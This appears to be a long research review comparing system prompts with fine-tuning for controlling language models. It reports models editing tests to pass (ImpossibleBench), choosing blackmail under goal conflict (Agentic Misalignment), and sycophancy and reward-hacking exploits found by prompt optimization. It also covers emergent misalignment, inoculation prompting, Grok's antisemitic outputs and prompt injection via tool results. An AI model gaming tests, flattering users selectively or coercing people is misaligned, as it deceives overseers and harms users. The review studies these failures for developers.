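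Fu and colleagues had less success when they moved prompts between two small models, so a developer shouldn't assume that an old prompt still fits. It may also contain rules that the new model no longer needs, like the 80% of Claude Code's system prompt that Anthropic deleted. A cheap way to update the prompt is to test it on the new model, rerun the search with it as the starting point, and try removing its longest sections.

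Prompt tuning can also affect which model a developer should pick. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) ranked five models from 2024 on eight tasks, first with one standard prompt for all of them and then with a prompt that TextGrad tuned for each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a closed commercial model did best with the standard prompt, but an open model with only eight billion weights did best after tuning.

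They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks. Ignoring ties, this means about six of the ten pairs among the five models kept their order, compared with five expected if the rankings were unrelated. Tau was highest (0.95) for sorting requests made to a digital assistant and lowest (−0.40) for answering questions as a product consultant.

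Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, and on a task like OpenbookQA, where the models all did very well, a few questions could change their order. They also didn't test reasoning models, and they withheld the models' names, which makes the results hard to reproduce. But the best score on every task rose after optimization, so a developer who compares models with one generic prompt isn't seeing their best performance.

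The shoe shop would therefore tune a prompt for each of the two or three most promising models before choosing one. At GEPA's prices, the extra searches would cost less than an hour of an employee's wages. Comparing models this way is especially worthwhile before fine-tuning, because spending $5,000 on training ties the shop to the model it picked.

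## How reliably prompted and trained behavior hold

The shoe shop's refund rule works only if the model tends to obey system prompts, and that tendency comes from training. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often compare a system prompt's priority to privileges in computing, where code enforces who may do what. In a language model, developers teach the priority with examples or rewards instead of enforcing it in code, so it can fail in situations the training didn't cover.

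How reliably a prompt works can depend on the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system prompts and user messages that disagreed about formatting, vocabulary or style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and the rest were unaffected by which message contained an instruction. On four of these conflicts, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt only 13% of the time. The researchers raised this to 53% by adjusting the numbers the model computes internally, without changing either message.

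Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on realistic system prompts with good replies, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The trained model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark in the study. It also beat DeepSeek R1, a far larger model whose input format doesn't separate the system prompt from the conversation. These models are now old, but companies that write prompts still depend on training that others did.

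### Long conversations

When a model generates a token, it weighs all the text in its context, a process called attention. The 50-token refund rule might be in a context of 500 tokens when a chat begins and 20,000 an hour later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the system prompt, and cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that in long agent runs, an early instruction such as "never modify production" may also drop out of the context.

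Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured the decline over 50 turns. They took constraints from real chats, such as not using pronouns, and had simulated users impose them on 11 models while asking everyday questions. A judge checked every reply and passed it only if it met all the constraints then in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns.

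| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row combines the effects of a longer conversation and more constraints. Suppose models follow one constraint 90% to 100% of the time at first, and 26% less often by turn 50. If they then had to follow three such constraints, with independent failures, the total drop from the initial rate would be roughly 60% to 67%. The number of constraints can therefore explain most of the drop in that row. Adding constraints one at a time also seems to reduce accuracy, which was lower after the third was added than when users gave all three at the start.

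When a user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level and then fell faster than before. This suggests that restating a rule should help. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier study in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points. The shop's software could repeat the refund rule every ten messages. However, Canaverde and colleagues tested users' rules about style and format, which may fade faster than a system prompt's rules about refunds.

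Trained behavior can also shift. Many models learn to answer in a reserved manner, for instance by saying they have no favorite programming language. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reserve lasts through real coding work. They copied long sessions at various points, asked each copy such a question, and compared its answer with one given after meaningless filler of similar length. After the real work, a model might name Python as its favorite. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after filler, on a judge's scale from 0 to 3.

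The shift appeared early and did not grow steadily, so the weakening influence of older text can't fully explain it. It also persisted after compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a session with a summary. Newer models still differ widely. In September 2026 tests, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

These numbers depend heavily on the judge model. Across 57 sessions, different judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift. A stated fondness for Python is harmless in itself, but in the long session four Anthropic models also broke an instruction to output only a single command more often.

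A conversation's topic may matter as much as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved much further from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

### Many simultaneous instructions

A model given many rules also tends to leave some out, because the rules compete for its attention. In IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 20 models had to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the 500, and most errors at high counts were omissions, according to Kutomanov's review. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a threshold and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily. At 150 to 200 instructions, models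 were noticeably more likely to miss those near the end of the list. The test used older models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may do better.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, hardly any answer from any of the five models was free of violations, however the researchers presented the rules. This sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently, the chance of a perfect answer is

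$$p^n$$

A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time gives a perfect answer less than 2% of the time. It would have to follow each rule 99.1% of the time for half its answers to be perfect. Developers comparing such studies need to check whether a score is the share of rules followed or the share of perfect answers.

Every rule in these tests applies to every answer, whereas most of the shop's rules apply rarely. That makes the shop's prompt easier to follow, but the agent has to recognize when a rule applies. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions for real agents, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. The best model met every constraint in fewer than 30% of the instructions, which corresponds to roughly 90% per constraint if failures are independent.

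Prohibitions may be less fragile than other rules. In a 2026 study by Mittal that Kutomanov reviews, models had to meet formatting requirements while working on increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall, and by up to 50% for requirements at the end of the answer, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. A plausible reason is that a model can follow a prohibition by doing nothing, while it has to retrieve the instruction to add a closing line after a long calculation.

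### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents often read a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where developers describe a project and its conventions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They built 138 tasks from 12 Python projects that had such files and used 300 more from better-known projects that had none. Four agents attempted each task without a file and with a model-written one. On the 138 tasks, the agents also worked with the developers' own file.

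The agents followed the files well. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. But the files had little effect on success, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and by 2 points on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. The model-written files also raised costs by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the others, because agents ran more tests, read more files and used more tokens on reasoning.

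The study can't rule out a useful gain, because its p-value of 0.21 for developers' files implies a 95% interval of about −1 to +6 points. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, so they would have missed other benefits, such as a file getting an agent to follow the project's naming conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study, of agents based on Codex, in which such files saved time and tokens.

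Overviews of the codebase seem to be the least useful content. Every file that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote included an overview, but agents took about as many steps to reach the relevant code with a file as without. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project. As with Anthropic's limit on response length, an agent can follow the instructions in these files without getting better at its job.

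### Conflict with a user's request

If a customer insists on a refund after two months, the agent has to recognize that the request conflicts with the prompt, decide which has priority, and act on that decision. It can fail at any of these steps. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kariyappa and Suh that sorts failures by step. The fix depends on which step failed. A clearer rule might help an agent notice the conflict, but an agent that notices it and still sides with the customer probably needs different training.

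*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 37 model variants on 2,336 scenarios. On average, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when the user contradicted it, but followed the user only 69.6% of the time when text returned by a tool contradicted the user. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not reliably do well on the second, so a developer whose agent reads web pages or emails has to test both.

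If 50 customers a week argued with the refund rule and the agent followed it 84.6% of the time, about eight would get an exception. This estimate is rough, because the benchmark's conflicts differ from the shop's and its average includes weaker models, but it is a good reason to enforce the rule in code as well.

Training can also improve resistance to instructions in tool results. On the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the original Llama 3.1 8B carried out instructions that an attacker had placed in tool results in 4.2% of cases. After Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it did so in none. It also completed 28% of the users' tasks, up from 25%, but that difference is within the margin of error.

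### Conflict with the task goal

Following an instruction can also keep an agent from finishing its task. RL often rewards a model for completing tasks, for example when its code passes the tests. If cheating sometimes earned that reward, the model may have learned to cheat, and an instruction not to cheat then has to counteract that habit.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent that followed the specification would fail them, so any pass meant that it had cheated. All four versions of the prompt prohibited editing the tests. The two loosest said little else. The strictest also prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. In another variation, the agent could end the run by flagging the task for a person.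 The table shows how often models cheated.

| Tasks | Model | Looser wording | Strictest wording | Strictest, with option to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | — |
| Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% | — |
| Large software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Large software projects | o3 | — | 49% | 12% |
| Large software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller drop |

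Prompt wording made no significant difference to the models' scores on the original short problems, so a developer who measured only performance would have had no reason to prefer the strict wording. The strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it much less in large projects, so a developer who tested it only on short problems would have greatly overestimated its effect.

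The rule against editing the tests was weak on its own. In large projects, over 79% of the cheating by Claude models consisted of editing the tests, so Opus 4.1 broke the rule in about 40% of tasks, even though it was explicit and written in capital letters. The option to flag a task probably helped because it gave the agent an acceptable way to finish. Zhong and colleagues also recommend making the tests read-only, which prevents editing regardless of the prompt, though agents can still write code that fits a faulty test. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may cheat at quite different rates.

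Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part, studied more serious conflicts. Models from every major provider in the study sometimes chose harmful actions such as blackmail when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. Some did so even when their instructions specifically prohibited it. Anthropic designed these situations to pressure models and knew of no such case in real use. The results are therefore evidence that a prohibition can fail, but a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary work.

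Compliance also depends on what a rule requires. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a system prompt that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and then had them build software in several steps. The agents were much more likely to abandon a rule that went against security or privacy than one that supported them. Values learned in training apparently overrode the prompt. This is reassuring when the prompt is bad, but it makes the agent less dependable for a company with a legitimate reason for its rule.

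Clearer instructions help some models. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed investments, and one version of the system prompt explicitly told them to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. GPT-5 Mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt included this instruction. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got marginally worse.

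### Trained and prompted character

The most direct comparison of prompts and training is *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which gave three small open models 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a caring one. The researchers described each persona in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions in character, and the researchers used DPO to train the small model to prefer those answers to its own. They then fine-tuned the small model on 12,000 reflections and conversations it had written in its new character.

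One test of how well personas hold added instructions to drop any role to 500 user messages, then had a classifier guess the persona from each reply. Personas set by a system prompt often gave way to a generic assistant. Trained personas held best on average across three models. Personas produced by steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, held well in two models and poorly in the third.

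In another test, the original model gave a generic first answer and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three fully trained models. It was 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the self-written material, so the amount and kind of training also matter.

GLM 4.5 Air, used as a judge, also rated the trained replies more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 57% for Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma result is not clearly different from chance. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the training examples, so it may have favored replies that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based scoring may introduce bias and circularity.

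This is good evidence that, in models with fewer than ten billion weights, a trained character is harder to dislodge than a prompted one. Larger models that are better trained to follow system prompts might hold a prompted character much longer. It is also debatable whether a model should always stay in character. A user who asks a sarcastic assistant to speak plainly may have a good reason, and a prompted model that complies is arguably the better product.

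*Point of Order* (2025) made a similar comparison with simulated speakers in civic meetings. Over a long simulation, fine-tuning reduced the average change in speakers' recognizability from 0.128 to 0.080. It did better than prompting in 12 of 18 matched comparisons, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Prompts can also suppress unwanted habits learned in training, as OpenAI presumably intended with Codex's rule about goblins. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used an automated search to find such habits in Claude models. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts sharply reduced failure rates, but some of the habits remained.

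## Side effects and ease of auditing

Codex needed its rule about goblins because of a side effect of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for following one of ChatGPT's personality settings.

### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which changes the system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also used RL to train its models to follow such prompts, and one of the reward signals encouraged the Nerdy style.

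After the launch of GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT‑5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI saw where it was concentrated. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

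$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975}\approx 78$$

The personality prompt partly explains this, since it asks for playful language. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex to compare RL outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half of them. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the advantage, but even a small advantage can add up over a long training run.

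OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions in replies without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, and a reward that applies only to Nerdy replies doesn't discourage goblin mentions in the others.

The habit then grew stronger because OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on outputs that mentioned goblins mentioned them more often. The fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4.

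The evidence is circumstantial because OpenAI reports no comparison model trained without the reward. But it is hard to think of another cause that would concentrate the effect so heavily in one personality and also produce what the reward scored more highly.

Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem, since nobody would have thought to test for the word "goblin". A developer could compare how often every word appears before and after training, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose a word appears in one of every 10,000 responses and becomes 2.75 times as common, as OpenAI measured for "goblin". If the developer checks 10,000 words with a Bonferroni correction, they need about 390,000 responses from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The shoe shop has only 4,000 conversations a week, so it would take much longer than ChatGPT to collect that many.

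### Repairs in training and in the prompt

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT‑5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT‑5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested GPT‑5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its mentions of goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt.

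The instruction about goblins needed no new training, but it affects only Codex and leaves the habit in the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the goblin references back.

The training repair deals with the cause and adds no text to the prompt, but it only helps models that OpenAI trains afterwards. Filtering by word is also crude, since it can discard a good fantasy story and will miss any tic that isn't on the list. Removing the reward should do more to prevent new tics, but OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of the training changes or the instruction.

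### Emergent misalignment

Goblins are mostly harmless, but narrow training can have much worse side effects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on subjects outside the training data. A model that learns to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from another known side effect of fine-tuning, a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests.

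Fine-tuning can have large side effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but 20.8% of answers were still misaligned with the better of two steering methods.

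Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. Model size and severity correlated at 0.67. If that figure comes from the 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.90, so it only weakly supports a size threshold. The Llama model has only 70 billion weights, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the problem as robust across model families and sizes.

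Some of this disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers rescored the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that has only become worse at answering can look malicious. The paper therefore proposes a benchmark that compares each model with its own earlier version, pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control, and reports capability and coherence separately.

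A developer can reduce the risk by training less. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Some vendors don't give customers access to intermediate versions of a model. Those customers can use a lower learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. To know when to stop, the developer has to test behavior unrelated to the task during training, because the task score may look fine even after the model becomes misaligned.

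There is good evidence that fine-tuning can activate a character the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a few directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to such a character. When researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned also made it misaligned.

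In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning damaged alignment more on some questions than on others, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The cause is still contested, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues that researchers can't yet test the competing explanations against each other.

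Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. The shoe shop's five hundred good replies carry a much smaller risk of this kind. They could still teach the model a harmless but annoying habit, as OpenAI's playful examples did.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the only available training data has a flaw that the developer doesn't want the model to learn. In inoculation prompting, the developer instructs the model to show the flaw during training and removes the instruction afterwards. If the instruction already makes the model show the flaw, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it.

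Two papers from October 2025 are called *Inoculation Prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the one by Wichers and colleagues, sketches the theory. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C, and let T*(O) be the level that the training signal O rewards most. Training pushes the trait toward T*(O) whatever the context. With an inoculation prompt as the context C_s, the remaining change is

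$$T^*(O)-T(M,C_s)$$

Suppose all the training examples contain insecure code, and the model writes such code 5% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to. Training has to raise the rate by 95 percentage points without the instruction but only 10 with it, so less of the trait should spread to other contexts when the instruction is included.

A good inoculation prompt should bring out the unwanted trait strongly without bringing out the skill the developer wants to teach. The developer can measure both effects before training. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training left less of it after training.

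Finding such a prompt can be hard. In the emergent misalignment experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to elicit either the specific fault or the broader misalignment, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

The method can work very well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave two small Qwen models arithmetic puzzles and the file that checked their answers, which they could edit to cheat. When the training prompt pointed to this loophole, the models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. Removing that text almost eliminated the cheating.

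But the models have still learned the behavior. The second *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) paper trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved normally with no system prompt, or with one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, as did even "You write secure code", which a software company might well put in its prompt. A developer who tested only the default prompt would have considered these models safe. *Inoculation Adapters* proposes using small sets of added weights instead of prompts, partly to leave fewer of these accidental triggers.

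Results in RL are less impressive than the Qwen experiment suggests. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking in coding tasks, found that inoculation gave modest, highly variable protection and reduced performance somewhat. Interventions based on a perfectly accurate monitor did better, preventing the hacking and matching or exceeding the performance of a model trained without a loophole. But real monitors make mistakes, and less accurate ones tended to hurt coding performance.

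The goblin case fits the theory fairly well, although OpenAI doesn't describe it this way. The Nerdy prompt called for playfulness but not for creatures, so it would have been a poor inoculation against goblins. The model had to learn from the reward to mention them, and the habit spread to replies without the prompt.

### Sixteen hours of an old Grok prompt

Prompt edits have side effects too. Anthropic's word limit, for example, apparently made Claude Code worse at programming. A more serious case began on 7 July 2025, when xAI updated the code behind the Grok account on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought back old instructions for interpreting users' posts.

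These instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system, and said it would publish the new system prompt.

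Instructions to match a user's tone are common and usually harmless. The shoe shop might use one to make its agent brief with brief customers, but the same instruction could lead the agent to be abusive to an abusive customer.

xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. The abrupt start supports this, but the prompt can't be the whole explanation. The old instructions apparently did not ask for antisemitism, and a model with firmer training against it might have refused to match such posts. xAI also deleted its line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each piece of text contributed.

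The incident also shows a practical limit on auditing prompts. The old instructions came in through a code change, so an employee who read only the current prompt file might never have seen them. To audit a prompt properly, a developer needs a record of the complete text the model received.

The rule xAI added on 15 July, against relying on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, was meant to fix a different problem. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model tended to infer that it should agree with xAI or Musk, and it searched for Musk's posts.

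### Reading an optimized prompt for exploits

Unlike RL, prompt optimization has to write any exploit it learns into the prompt. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested whether this makes reward hacking easier to find by running GEPA and RL on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

| Setting | Task | Exploit that earned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint at a wrong answer | Follow the hint |
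| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users with false or speculative ideas | Agree with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with skeptics |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases (rock, roll, dice), then critique the result | Insist that every link is valid |

A large majority of the GEPA-optimized prompts that caused frequent hacking described how to carry out the exploit. In all three settings, RL-trained models that hacked about as often mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning.

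The difference was especially clear for sycophancy. One optimized prompt instructed the model to scan its saved memories of the user, then debunk the idea if the user consults doctors or lawyers and confirm it if the user follows AI advice without review. The RL-trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe what they were telling users, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting and skeptical users differently.

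These tasks favored the prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them first. In programming, cheating usually takes planning, so a model's reasoning is more likely to reveal it. Reading one prompt is still much less work than reading the reasoning behind thousands of replies, and the prompt covers situations that have not come up yet.

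A developer who finds exploitative instructions in a prompt can delete them, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitization. They had a language model remove these instructions and keep the rest. The flawed reward generally fell, as it should, the rate of hacking fell, and performance on the intended task generally improved. In the sycophancy example, the shortened and sanitized prompt had the model cite a lack of scientific evidence and suggest steps such as therapy, whoever the user was.

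The developer can also use the discovery to fix the reward before any RL. This would mean removing the hints from the multiple-choice data and hiding the model's self-critique from the grader in the word-chain task. If OpenAI had run such a search against its Nerdy reward, the resulting prompt might have included advice to use creature metaphors, which a reader would have noticed.

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL. Giving GEPA an RL-trained model's outputs narrowed the gap, even without the model's reasoning. Exploiting the flaw was one way to raise the reward, so a lower reward is not purely a disadvantage. More worryingly, RL may also have found exploits that are hard to put into words and that no prompt would reveal.

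A prompt also doesn't have to mention what the model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-critique even before optimization, so the optimized prompt didn't need to tell it to. Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task to make the model list possible faults. For the same reason, someone who reads the shoe shop's prompt won't learn that the model is naturally too generous with refunds.

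Sanitization sometimes left text that still caused hacking, though less than before. One leftover line described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When a question's hint was a fake grading script, this line made the model more likely to copy the script's answer. Another was an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A careful human reader might have removed both lines, but only after working out why they were there.

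### What readable text leaves unexplained

A prompt can also raise its judge's scores without improving the work, even if nothing in it looks like an exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system that reviewed items for defects. After a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge favored, the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Someone reading the revision would have seen only some new technical terms, so detecting the problem required a separate measure of defects.

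Corrupted feedback can also mislead prompt optimizers, for example into deleting rules that were correct.

Long prompts are also harder to audit. Singhal and colleagues found that existing optimizers produced prompts 14.7 times as long as the originals, or prompts with 34% repetitive content. Their own optimizer, PrefPO, reduced these problems by a factor of three to five. Biddulph and Carroll instead shortened finished prompts automatically by removing parts that did not contribute to the reward. Shortening makes exploits easier to spot, but it could also remove a safety rule that the reward does not measure.

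Even a short, clear prompt doesn't show how the optimizer arrived at it. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA with a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They argue that the search is a black box because GEPA rewrites prompts without labeling the problem each rewrite is meant to fix. Their alternative, VISTA, first proposes a labeled hypothesis about the cause of the failures and then rewrites the prompt to address it, so a developer can check both the hypothesis and the new prompt.
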